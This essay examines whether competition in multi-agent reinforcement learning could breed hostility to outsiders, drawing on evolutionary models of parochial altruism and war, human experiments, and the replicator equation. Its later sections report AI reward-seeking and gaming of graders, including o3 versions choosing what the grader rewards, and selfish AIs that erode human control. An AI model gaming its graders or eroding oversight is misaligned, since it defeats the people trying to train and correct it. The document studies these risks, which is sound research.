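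The most direct way to tell an inherited tendency from a response to circumstances would be to move the animals to a different environment. Wrangham describes something close to this test for another kind of social behaviour. Olive baboons live in large groups in which females mate with many males, while hamadryas baboons form small families around a single male. Both keep their own arrangement after many generations in captivity, without the food supply that favoured it, which is good evidence of a disposition in the sense of claim 5. It would be unethical to raise chimpanzees in plenty and then present them with lone strangers to see what they do, but experimenters can run the equivalent test on learning agents.

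## How hostility to outsiders and generosity to insiders could evolve together

Low-risk attacks like those of chimpanzees don't require self-sacrifice, but the dangerous fights of western Alaska are harder to explain, because a man who stayed home would have shared in any victory without taking the risk.

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, proposed that selection could favour people who fight even though it harms them, if altruism towards one's own group and parochialism spread together. By parochialism they mean hostility to outsiders, not just a preference for insiders. Each trait harms its bearer and would die out alone. But a group whose members have both traits will fight, and will tend to beat groups whose members don't have both.

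### The model as an algorithm

The simulated population consists of 20 groups of 26 agents. The 26 agents represent one generation of a group of about 78 people, roughly three forager bands acting together. Each agent has two genes with two variants each, so there are four types of agent.

| Type | Contributes to its group | Gains from peaceful contact with other groups | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
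| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Parochial non-altruists dislike outsiders but won't risk their lives for the group, so only parochial altruists fight. Every agent starts as a tolerant non-altruist, and the other types first appear by mutation. The program that Choi and Bowles set out in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) then runs through these steps 50,000 times, once for each generation:

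1. Each group meets another. The meeting is hostile with probability 1 − T₁T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are the shares of tolerant agents in the two groups.
2. If the meeting is peaceful, each tolerant agent gains 0.001 for every tolerant agent on the other side, or 0.026 at most.
3. If it is hostile, war breaks out with probability D, the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore leave each other alone.
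4. The group with more fighters wins the war with probability ½ + ½D. Otherwise the war is a draw, so the weaker group never wins.
5. Each fighter on either side dies with probability 0.14. If one side has lost, each of its surviving members then dies with probability 2.5D, which means that a gap of 0.4 or more wipes out the losers.
6. Children of randomly chosen members of the winning group take the places of the dead on both sides.
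7. Within each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally.
8. Agents have children in proportion to their payoffs, and a child takes each gene from either parent at random. The parents die, and a quarter of each group moves elsewhere.

Choi and Bowles made some of these choices to avoid building their conclusion into the model. Children inherit the two genes separately, so altruism and parochialism have no built-in tendency to occur in the same agent. Each group also keeps a fixed size unless it conquers another, so a generous group can't spread its genes just by prospering in peace.

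### One meeting between two groups

Suppose that 40% of the first group are tolerant and 50% are parochial altruists, while 70% of the second group are tolerant and 20% are parochial altruists. Their meeting is hostile with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. A hostile meeting turns into war with probability 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In a war, the first group wins with probability 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and draws with probability 0.35. The probability of conquest is therefore 0.72 × 0.3 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14, or about one in seven meetings between two such groups.

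When the first group wins, it loses about two of its 13 fighters. The second group loses 14% of its roughly five fighters and then 75% of its remaining members, or about 20 of its 26 members in total. Children of the first group replace them.

For an individual in the first group, the risk of fighting outweighs the benefit. One extra fighter raises the group's share of fighters by 1/26, which adds slightly less than 2 percentage points to the group's chance of winning a war, but that fighter has a 14% risk of dying in the war.

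In the weaker group, however, an extra fighter makes war less likely and defeat both less likely and less deadly. By the published formulas, a tolerant member who became a fighter would reduce his own risk of dying in this meeting from 10.5% to 9.5%. So fighting isn't always self-sacrifice, even in this model. Choi and Bowles claim only that it is in most states of the population, where an agent who switched to parochial altruism would lose more than it gained from its own contribution to the group.

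### Why each trait needs the other

A tolerant altruist gives up 0.01 and gets back 0.02/26, or less than 0.001, whatever the others do, so it has fewer children than the non-altruists around it. A parochial non-altruist loses up to 0.026 from peaceful contact and gets nothing in return, because it doesn't fight. A meeting becomes a war only if there are parochials to make it hostile and altruists willing to fight.

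Once enough agents have both traits, the population can settle into either of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of agents are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. Tolerant agents benefit from contact with other groups, and wars are too rare to make up for what parochial altruists lose within their own groups.

In the warlike state, two-thirds of agents are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. Tolerant agents gain little, since peaceful contact requires tolerance on both sides, and a group short of fighters is likely to meet one that isn't. Most hostile meetings still find the groups too evenly matched to go to war. Wars are most frequent when between 40% and 70% of the population are parochial altruists. In the warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of what Choi and Bowles estimate for early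 foragers.

Occasionally, a chance run of unusual battles, migrations and mutations pushes the population past a tipping point, and selection then moves it to the other state. The transition sometimes takes fewer than 200 generations (about 5,000 years).

Choi and Bowles claim only that war could have favoured both traits, which their simulation demonstrates. They acknowledge that nobody has found genes like the ones in their model. Their agents are also born into groups and can recognise outsiders from the start. The model can therefore show how hostility to outsiders spreads once groups exist, but in the argument about learning agents, claim 4 also requires coalitions to harden into groups, which the model does not show.

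### Group size, migration and conquest

The warlike state depends on differences between groups, because war can't favour one kind of group if all groups are the same. When Choi and Bowles made the groups larger or increased migration, the groups became more alike, and parochial altruists and war deaths became rarer. Making defeats deadlier had the opposite effect.

Lehmann and Feldman, in *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (2008), worked out these effects with algebra. They studied two traits in men. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack, and bravery makes it more likely to win. Let C be the cost of belligerence to each man who has it, and B the increase in the group's chance of attacking if all its men have it. In large groups, belligerence spreads when

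C/B < 2ux(1 − m)[1 + k(1 − m)²] / N[1 − (1 − m)²(1 − k)], with k = 2aux(1 − x).

Here N is the number of men in a group, m the share of people who migrate, a the chance that a group attacks, u the chance that the attackers win, and x the share of a conquered group's places that the winners take. The condition for bravery is the same, except that 4x replaces the first 2ux. Selection on bravery is therefore at least twice as strong, because bravery helps a group defend itself as well as attack.

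The table gives the highest C/B at which each trait still spreads, assuming a fifth of groups attack, attackers win half the time, and winners take half the places.

| Men per group | Migration | Belligerence | Bravery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 0.081 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.041 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 25% | 0.017 | 0.066 |

With 50 men and 10% migration, for example, bravery that adds 10 percentage points to the group's chance of winning can evolve even if it reduces each man's expected offspring by up to 1.6%. At 25% migration, the rate that Choi and Bowles used, the limit is about 0.7%. These limits leave little room for bravery that often gets men killed in battle.

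Lehmann and Feldman also disagree with Choi and Bowles about why bravery spreads. Choi and Bowles thought that kinship played no part, since their groups were large and their agents mated and migrated at random. But when migration is limited, members of a group share recent ancestors even if they don't seek out relatives. Conquest raises relatedness further, as when one group's children fill 20 of another's 26 places. When Lehmann and Feldman set relatedness to zero in their equations, selection for belligerence fell markedly. Much of what looks like sacrifice for the group may therefore be help to relatives.

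Their result also depends on the assumption that a father's genes control how brave his sons are. A father loses less from a son's death than the son does, so selection for bravery could be half as strong if the sons' own genes controlled it. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* criticizes researchers more broadly for giving little thought to whose interests determine whether a group goes to war.

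In *Leaders of war*, by Sankey, Hunt and colleagues, a single leader decides whether its group escalates a dispute. Each simulated agent has three genes, which set how readily it escalates as leader, how hard it fights as leader, and how hard it fights as a follower. If both leaders escalate, the side with the greater total effort wins, and agents that fight harder are more likely to die. Followers fought less hard when groups could grow larger, when more agents migrated and when groups met less often. Their leaders fought harder to make up for it, but also started fewer fights. In the opposite conditions, followers fought hard and leaders tended to fight less hard.

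Across 150 runs, leaders' readiness to escalate rose and fell almost exactly with followers' effort (a correlation of 0.999). Much of this could be because heavier losses from war discourage both, but the link remained when Sankey and colleagues held those losses fixed. No population became entirely peaceful, since an aggressive group always gains when the groups around it back down. The model fits people less well than it fits hyenas, because leaders of large human groups tend to contribute less to the fighting, perhaps because they can punish followers who refuse.

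The results also depend on the assumption that winners replace losers. In *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, Lehmann (2011) compared winners that settle the losers' territory with winners that carry off resources and raise more children at home for one generation. Selection for both traits was stronger when the winners settled the territory, so a theory built on conquest may overstate how strongly raiding selects for them. Lehmann also found that the formulas in the 2008 paper describe war before migration, although that paper had placed war afterwards. If war comes after migration, selection is weaker because some of the fighters are newcomers without relatives in the group.

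Whether bravery can evolve in very large groups depends on how effort turns into victory. If the outcome depends on the ratio between the two sides' efforts, one man's bravery matters less as groups grow, and selection for it eventually vanishes. If it depends on the difference, group size has no effect on that selection. But in *Tribal war drove human evolution of aggression* (2008), Lehmann said that the model he built with Feldman doesn't help to explain wars between states.

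### Preferring insiders without any war

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, show that a preference for one's own kind can prevail even without war. Their agents choose partners from a large population and play a game in pairs. An outcome is stable when no agent wants to break the agreement with its partner, and no two agents would both do better by leaving their partners for each other. Preferences that bring higher payoffs become more common.

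In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, two selfish agents both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Agents that maximise the pair's total payoff can instead be exploited by selfish partners. Suppose one way of doing a task pays one partner 5 and the other 1, while any other way pays 2 each. Such an agent will accept the 1 and let a selfish partner take the 5, because the total is 6 rather than 4.

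Wang and Wu's "parochial efficient" agents avoid both problems. They get no satisfaction from playing with any other type, and they maximise the total payoff when playing with their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they pair up and earn 3 each, so the selfish agents have to play one another and earn 1 each.

This works even when agents can't see each other's types and know only a public label and how common each type is among those who carry it. A parochial agent paired with an outsider gets nothing it values, so it loses nothing by trying a new partner, even if that partner is also an outsider. A second kind of agent, which puts efficiency first and its own payoff second, does just as well when types are visible. But when types are hidden, it may stay in a bad match because a new partner with a misleading label could leave it worse off.

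Wang and Wu's result describes the partnerships that remain once nobody wants to switch, and it assumes that finding a new partner is effortless, when it is much harder for real people. Still, their agents avoid outsiders but never give up anything to hurt them, which is much closer to neglect than to hate. Experiments showing that people favour insiders are therefore not evidence that war selected for this favouritism.

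### Do people harm outsiders when they don't need to?

In *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015) looked for outright hostility in Swiss students. They put the students in groups of three with matching coloured shirts and gave each student 30 units of money per round. Students could keep each unit or put it into one of three projects. Project A doubled the unit and split it among the student's own group. Project B paid the group the same amount but took the extra unit from another group. Project C destroyed the unit and one of the other group's. The other group could not retaliate.

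Students put about 9 units into A, 5 into B and 1 into C. Anyone who only wanted to help their group could have used A, so the money in B suggests indifference or hostility to the victims. Of the 33 students who used B, 17 gave harming the other group as a reason, usually along with helping their own. Harm without a benefit to their own group was rare, but people seem quite willing to harm others when it also helps their side.

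The sample was small, with 48 students able to attack. In an earlier experiment, where each group could harm the other, participants mostly chose to help their own group peacefully. Cacault and colleagues suspect that fear of retaliation held them back. If they are right, the students resembled Wrangham's chimpanzees, which attack when their victim can do little to fight back.

### Does conflict make people both kinder and more hostile?

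Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, described the results of earlier tests of parochial altruism as mixed. Measurement was part of the problem, because researchers often inferred people's feelings about outsiders from how they divided money between themselves and others. A selfish person keeps everything in such a task, whatever they feel about outsiders. In later work, Böhm and colleagues added a second set of choices, in which participants divided money between an insider and an outsider and got nothing themselves. They used both sets in five studies with 1,121 people.

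| Participants | Number | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| German students of engineering or business | 156 | Both preferences were fairly stable over two weeks |
| Fans of two rival German football clubs | 193 | Altruism and parochialism each predicted paying to help one's side at the other's expense |
| US Democrats and Republicans | 425 | The same, even with a harmless way of helping available |
| Nyangatom people in Ethiopia | 111 | Those living near enemy groups were more altruistic but no more parochial |
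| US adults with several group loyalties | 236 | They were more parochial where they saw more conflict, but no more altruistic |

The second and third studies support the idea that altruism and parochialism are separate preferences and that both contribute to conflict. However, these preferences don't explain much of the conflict. Among the Democrats and Republicans, the two preferences together with age and gender accounted for 4% of the variation in harmful contributions.

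The results give less support to the idea that the two traits go together. In every study except the Ethiopian one, more altruistic people tended to be less parochial, with correlations of around 0.5. The Ethiopian study found no correlation among the Nyangatom, whose wars with their neighbours often kill people. Of all the measurements, 43% showed people who were generous and treated both groups alike, while 14% showed people who were generous but favoured insiders. At most 6% could have shown a wish to hurt outsiders.

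Choi and Bowles's model also implies that conflict should raise altruism and parochialism together. The last two studies each found only one of these changes. This may be because the Ethiopian study compared places with more and less fighting, while the American one compared how intense people thought a conflict was. Also, 100 of the 111 Nyangatom fell into the same mildly parochial category, which made any difference in parochialism hard to detect. But better measurement won't remove another mismatch with the model. In the American study, the same person was more parochial towards one rival group than another, while an agent in the model is hostile either to all outsiders or to none.

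Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, tested the same prediction in Belfast, where Catholics and Protestants have a long history of violence. They paid residents £5 for answering a survey, then invited each person to give the money to either a Catholic primary school, a Protestant primary school or the charity Save the Children. Each person was offered only one of these recipients and didn't know it was an experiment. About 76% gave to a school of their own side and 52% to a school of the other side. People gave to the charity as often as to their own side's schools, so there was no sign of special generosity to insiders.

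The residents who felt most threatened by the other side had a 20% chance of giving to its school, compared with 64% for those who felt least threatened. The most threatened residents were no more generous to their own side. Silva and Mace found the same pattern when they dropped stamped letters on pavements. In the most threatened neighbourhoods, residents posted far fewer of the letters addressed to the other side's charity, and no more of those addressed to their own.

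A few months later, riots broke out over when the city hall should fly the Union flag, and the two researchers went back to two of the neighbourhoods. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (2015) reports that average donations fell by about £1 during the riots. Donations to people's own side fell by £1.23, though with only 228 donations in total this drop could be due to chance. They then rose by £1.04 within months of the riots. These results show no sign that the conflict drew people closer to their own group.

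Silva and Mace think the theory may assume too much about what helps a group win. In Choi and Bowles's model, and in a related one that García and van den Bergh published in 2011, altruism always helps the group more than it harms the altruist. But a donation to a primary school may not help one's side in a dispute about flags. This is a fair point, though it also limits what the Belfast results can show, because what people do with £5 can't refute a theory about people who risk their lives in war. Earlier studies elsewhere found more generosity after violence. In Burundi, for example, those who had suffered most in the conflict between Hutus and Tutsis gave more to anonymous neighbours, but those neighbours could have belonged to either side.

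Chimpanzees cooperate more when outsiders threaten, but the review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* avoids the word "altruism" because nobody has shown that they sacrifice themselves for the group. It puts more weight on personal ties. *Intergroup conflict* (2022) summarizes evidence that grooming and sharing food before an encounter strengthen these ties, which help chimpanzees act together. Every member of a chimpanzee community knows the others, so a male can support particular partners without being generally willing to help group members. This makes chimpanzees better evidence for claim 3, that attackers form coalitions, than for the evolution of parochial altruism.

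### Genes or customs

Researchers have read Choi and Bowles's model in two ways. In the genetic reading, which Choi and Bowles emphasised, altruism and parochialism are inherited traits that changed over thousands of years. In the cultural reading, they are preferences that people acquire and lose within a lifetime or over a few generations. Böhm and colleagues say that most scholars now find the genetic reading implausible, because critics have attacked the extra assumptions that Choi and Bowles used to fit the model to early foragers. Hannes Rusch, one of Böhm's co-authors, had earlier edited a collection on the theory's pitfalls.

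Culture makes the model's conditions easier to meet. Migrants keep their genes for life, but they can take up the customs of the group they join, so groups can stay different even when many people move between them. Lehmann and Feldman note that if people pass on belligerence and bravery culturally, the members of a group can remain alike however large the group is. Conquest also needs less killing, because defeated people can adopt the winners' customs instead of being replaced by the winners' children.

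The cultural reading also fits better with how fast people change. Choi and Bowles write that teaching and experience can redirect or even override human parochialism, and that conclusions about present-day behaviour would require a model with cultural learning. But this reading is easier to defend than to confirm. Neither of the studies that looked for changes in both preferences found both, and in Belfast people under threat became less generous to outsiders without becoming more generous to insiders.

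The data fit best with hostility aimed at a particular rival, which grows with how threatened people feel by that rival. This partly supports claim 4, since a Belfast school's religion alone changed who gave to it. It gives little support to claim 5, because someone who is hostile to one group and relaxed about another doesn't seem to have a general disposition against outsiders.

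## How learning by reward differs from natural selection

In the evolutionary models, hostility spreads because hostile individuals or groups leave more descendants. Most learning agents don't reproduce; training instead changes a single policy repeatedly, and rewards determine the direction of each change. The two processes are still similar in that both make successful behaviour more frequent.

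| | Natural selection | Ordinary MARL |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Individuals in a population | The actions that one agent tries |
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Exploration, usually some randomness in choosing actions |
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | A reward that the designer chose |
| What the process keeps | The genes of individuals that reproduced | Changes to the policy that make well-rewarded actions likelier |
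| Time | Many generations | Many episodes of one agent's training |
| Level | Genes and individuals, sometimes groups | Each agent's own reward, unless the designer shares it |

In natural selection, success is always measured by offspring, whereas the designer of a simulation can reward any behaviour, including leaving others alone. So a conclusion about what selection favours applies to a simulation only if the reward ranks behaviours roughly as reproductive success would.

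### The same equation

Evolutionary theorists describe competition between strategies with the replicator equation, which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) writes as

dx_k/dt = x_k [ (Ax)_k − xᵀAx ]

Here x_k is the share of the population that uses strategy k, and A is the table of payoffs. (Ax)_k is the average payoff of strategy k against the present population, and xᵀAx is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy spreads if its payoff is above the population average.

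Cross learning, one of the oldest rules for learning by reward, involves no population. The agent has a probability π_k of taking each action k. When it takes action k and earns a reward r between 0 and 1, it makes two changes:

- π_k rises by η · r · (1 − π_k);
- the probability π_j of every other action j falls by η · r · π_j.

The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. Any reward above zero strengthens the action that earned it, even a poor one. But the probabilities have to add up to 1, so a poor action loses more when the agent does something else than it gains when the agent takes it. Averaged over the actions the agent might take, the change is

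E[Δπ_k] = η · π_k [ r_k − Σ_j π_j r_j ]

This has the same form as the replicator equation, with an action's reward in place of a strategy's payoff. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that the learner's path converges to the replicator's as η approaches zero. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey, uses this theorem to link evolutionary game theory with reinforcement learning.

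Suppose an agent attacks with probability 0.2 and otherwise forages. An attack always earns a reward of 0.6, foraging always earns 0.5, and η is 0.1.

- If it attacks, the probability of attacking rises from 0.2 to 0.248.
- If it forages, that probability falls from 0.2 to 0.19.
- The average change is 0.2 × 0.048 − 0.8 × 0.01 = +0.0016.

In a population of animals with the same payoffs, where a fifth of the animals attack, the average payoff is 0.52. The share of attackers therefore grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.016, or 0.0016 in a tenth of a unit of time, which matches the agent's average change per step. The agent moves towards attacking on average, even though it becomes less likely to attack on four steps out of five.

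The match holds only on average. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner's policy stops changing once the probability of an action reaches 0 or 1. By an approximation that geneticists use for small populations, roughly 30% of the learners in this example would almost stop attacking through bad luck, although attacking earns more reward. With η at 0.01, only about one in 100,000 would. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi caution that replicator analyses of MARL often average out this randomness. An agent that stays peaceful in one training run is therefore weak evidence that peaceful behavior earned more reward.

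Most modern agents use policy gradients instead of Cross learning. The network gives each action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the score of action k changes in proportion to π_k(Q_k − v), where π_k is the action's probability, Q_k its expected reward and v the average expected reward. The replicator equation has the same form but describes probabilities instead of scores. With two actions whose rewards differ by d, the probability p of attacking changes at the rate 2p²(1 − p)²d under the policy gradient, compared with p(1 − p)d under the replicator equation. Both change p in the same direction, but when p is 1%, the policy gradient does so at about 2% of the replicator's speed.

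This matters for claim 5, that aggression outlasts the competition that produced it. An agent that attacks 99% of the time will be just as slow to stop once attacking is no longer rewarded. An experimenter might mistake that slowness for an aggressive disposition, but it comes from the learning rule and would also appear in an agent trained to do something harmless.

Two agents that learn separately can also reach an outcome that a single population wouldn't. In Chicken, with the payoffs from the first section, attacking earns 1 point more than yielding if the other player yields, and 1 point less if the other attacks. A single population settles where half of all moves are attacks, but this balance is unstable for two separate learners. If one attacks slightly more than half the time, the other does better by yielding, which increases the first agent's gain from attacking. One becomes the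 aggressor and the other the victim, even though they started out almost identical and neither has a lasting advantage in strength.

These equations describe games in which a move doesn't change the surroundings. In other games, such as those where agents eat food that takes time to regrow, actions change later payoffs. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends the link to these games by treating learning as happening on two separate timescales. The equation is a good guide to the direction in which reward changes an agent's behavior, but it is less reliable for predicting what a large neural network will finally learn to do in a complicated environment.

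### What ordinary training leaves out

Ordinary MARL lacks four things that the evolutionary arguments depend on:

- Death doesn't remove a policy. An agent that loses a fight misses some reward and then returns with the same network.
- Agents have no offspring, so a successful policy can't spread by inheritance.
- Agents don't migrate between groups. In self-play they usually run the same network anyway, so migration would have no differences to blur.
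- Winning groups don't replace losing ones.

Wrangham's argument that attacks benefit the attacker when the risk is low doesn't depend on any of these, because it compares only what an attacker stands to gain and lose. But the harm of losing a fight, relative to the benefit of winning, can be very different for learning agents. In the chimpanzee example, the harm of a wound (C) was 50 times the benefit of a dead rival (b). Suppose instead that two agents each collect an apple every five steps. The loser of a fight is out for 25 steps, and the winner collects the loser's apples in the meantime. The winner then gains 5 apples and the loser misses out on 5, so b equals C.

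With b and C both at 1 point and the same odds as before, each attacker at three to one gains 0.56 on average, where the chimpanzees lost 1.40. A lone attacker facing one victim breaks even, where it previously lost 9.80. Learning agents should therefore attack at odds that chimpanzees would avoid, unless the designer makes the penalty for defeat much larger. Agents can also lose thousands of fights during training and improve their policy slightly after each one, whereas a chimpanzee that dies in its first fight learns nothing from it.

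Learning by reward doesn't reproduce altruism that depends on group extinction. In the Choi and Bowles model, selection could favour fighters who risked more than they gained only because the winners' children replaced the losers. An agent that learns from its own reward doesn't benefit from such replacement. If fighting lowers its reward overall, each update makes it fight less, however much its group gains.

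Among clones, natural selection favours a sacrifice whenever it helps the others more than it harms the one who makes it. Self-play does not have this effect under the usual learning rule, even though the agents run the same network, because the rule credits an action only with the reward of the agent that took it. Two copies of one learner therefore learn to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, just as two selfish strangers would. When learning agents do make sacrifices for a group, there must be another explanation, such as a reward that teammates share or a partner who later repays the favour.

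### Putting selection back

Experimenters can combine learning by reward with selection, as *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) did in two games for five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so players who pick greedily destroy the supply. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to "tag" another, who then loses 50 points.

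The population held 50 policies, from which the program drew five players for each episode of 1,000 steps. Reinforcement learning trained the policies on rewards for apples, tagging penalties, and an internal bonus. A second, tiny network, called the reward network, computed the bonus from how much all five players had recently earned, so an agent could receive a bonus when others did well. On a slower timescale, an evolutionary algorithm copied successful networks and mutated some of their settings. This brought back inheritance and meant that a policy could be permanently lost from the population.

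Wang and colleagues varied who played together and at what level selection acted on the reward networks.

| Players in an episode | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No reward in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent, selected by that agent's score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperators grouped together | None | Same as with random players |
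| Cooperators grouped together | One per agent, selected by that agent's score | Very high in both |
| Random | One for all five, selected by the group's total score | About as high as the best of the others |

Copying successful policies was not enough to produce cooperation in Harvest. Groups collected 400 apples, which is what a group gets when everyone picks as fast as possible. Cooperation appeared among randomly grouped players when the reward network was selected on the whole group's score, even though each policy was still selected on its own score.

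Selection on the group's score also reduced aggression. In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks tagged each other more than agents that shared a network based on recent rewards. That makes sense, because each hit lowers the group's score by 51 points. A shared network that instead used forecasts of the players' future rewards did worse and led to more tagging, probably because agents first had to learn to make good forecasts.

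The evolved reward networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, giving agents a bonus for others' success was enough. In Harvest, the networks combined two opposing terms, which Wang and colleagues think may have kept players from taking too many apples. This suggests that selection does more than raise or lower a single level of generosity.

The experiment depends on each agent having access to the exact rewards of all the others. Wang and colleagues note that it is not a standard example of group selection, because policies keep moving between reward networks. They suggest that a shared reward network may be more like a cultural norm, which can spread even if the individuals who follow it don't.

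The fact that the groups never met matters more for the dispute about parochial altruism. A reward network spread because its group earned a lot, without taking anything from another group. Choi and Bowles had ruled this out by fixing the size of every group that didn't conquer another. Once prosperity alone could spread a trait, cooperation evolved without war. This weakens the idea that altruism needs hostility to outsiders, but only for groups that can grow by doing well in peace. To test the theory's claim about hostility, experimenters would have to let the groups raid each other and replace the losers with copies of the winners.

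Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues (2018) added another missing part of natural selection, population growth, in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*. Self-play keeps the number of agents fixed, but in their system a subpopulation grows when its average reward rises, much as Thomas Malthus thought preindustrial human populations grew with income. The changing numbers alter the competition each agent faces, which pushes agents to explore behaviour they wouldn't otherwise reach. Where agents could benefit from a division of labour, the method exploited it better than self-play algorithms did.

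In Malthusian reinforcement learning, a subpopulation shrinks because it earns little reward, whatever the cause, so conquest isn't built into the system. Later work has moved towards describing whole populations of learners. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, for example, studies how very large populations change when their members learn. Neither the replicator equation nor a two-player experiment can show this by itself.

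### Does a drive to dominate need an evolutionary past?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that AI systems have no reason to seek power over anyone, because the will to survive and dominate came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. They said people expect AI to seek power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate others, but that intelligence is only a means to an end, like horns or claws. They point to elephants, which are highly intelligent. Males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, while females of the Asian species live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

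In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that being smart "is not the same as wanting something." He argues that humans combine reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is "an inherently competitive process."

Pinker's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone produces a lust for power, but a much weaker answer to the worry about competitive training, because he attributes that lust to competition. If competition between animals gave them these goals, competition between programs might do something similar. The equations above show that learning can reinforce whatever beats a rival without births or deaths, and Baker's agents killed each other over food despite having no evolutionary past.

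Survival is also harder to separate from other goals than Zador and LeCun suggest. An agent collects no reward after rivals remove it from a game, so training will usually favour staying in the game even if the designer never mentions survival. Zador and LeCun could fairly reply that an agent which protects itself in one game may not care about survival anywhere else. Arguments about evolutionary history can't settle that dispute, which is about claim 5.

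Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, including AI systems. He expects companies and users to keep and copy the AI systems that serve them best, and argues that systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may last longer. "Selfish" in this argument describes an effect and needn't involve a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, gives the example of AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. It counts this behavior as selfish because it reduces human control.

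Some of this selection already happens, and it can eliminate a policy, or at least a running copy of it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of a model, carry those that earned rewards into the next round and drop the others. Customers do something similar when they give the next job to the instance that finished the last one.

The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is that people do much of the selecting and can select for good behaviour, as dog breeders have selected for tameness. How well this works depends on how much of the agent's behaviour they can observe. *Alignment by Socialization* also describes sandboxes in which an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task, so an agent that harms a bystander along the way scores as well as one that doesn't.

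Even if Hendrycks is right, his argument implies neglect of outsiders more than hatred. In the first section's utility function, little regard for people means a γ near zero rather than a negative one. Each instance in these loops also survives or disappears because of its own actions, so the loops don't select for sacrifice for a group. Such selection could produce agents that harm others when they benefit from it (claims 1 and 2) without producing anything like parochial altruism.

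### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

Whether training breeds hostility is partly a matter of measurement. Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to track how common a trait becomes, and for the replicator equation it takes a simple form:

rate of change in the average trait = Cov(reward, trait)

The covariance on the right is positive if behaviour that shows the trait tends to earn more reward than behaviour that doesn't. In the example of attacking and foraging, suppose the agent flashes a red light whenever it attacks. The light earns no reward, but flashes become more common exactly as fast as attacks do.

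*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea with a small policy and an artificial trait. The reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The trait was correlated with quality but didn't itself affect the reward. It became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the Price equation closely reproduced these changes. A trait that no available action displayed could not spread, whatever its correlation with reward.

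Hostility to outsiders could spread in the same way if it happened to accompany success, and it would fade if peaceful behaviour earned more reward. But training can reinforce this hostility only if the agent is able to show it. A grid-world agent that can't see which group others belong to can't treat outsiders differently, so training it can't provide evidence for claim 4. Language models are more worrying because they have learned about many kinds of group hatred from text before reinforcement learning starts.

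Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, so that researchers can compare and test explanations they previously argued about in words. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

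In an extreme case where training consists of 100 equally common environments, a trick that works in only one of them earns reward in 1% of episodes, while a strategy that works everywhere can earn it in all of them. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a toy model, that reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate even when it starts out very rare, if training is varied enough.

An agent trained in a single arena where food is always scarce can do well with a fixed habit of attacking. An agent trained in several arenas, some of which penalize attacks, does better by checking what each one rewards. Varied training may therefore make a general hostility to outsiders less likely, but the agent would still attack wherever it expected attacking to increase its reward. This behavior resembles the flexible response Ferguson sees in chimpanzees more than the urge Wrangham describes.

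The evidence that training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's model o3, from a training run without safety training, were more likely to choose what they predicted their grader would reward. vigji's blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which part of training is responsible.

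## Scarce resources and aggression between individual learners

A learning agent has to discover when attacking raises its reward before it can use attacks to that end. The best-known test of whether ordinary learners discover this is Gathering, the two-player apple game from the first section, in which hitting the rival brings no direct reward.

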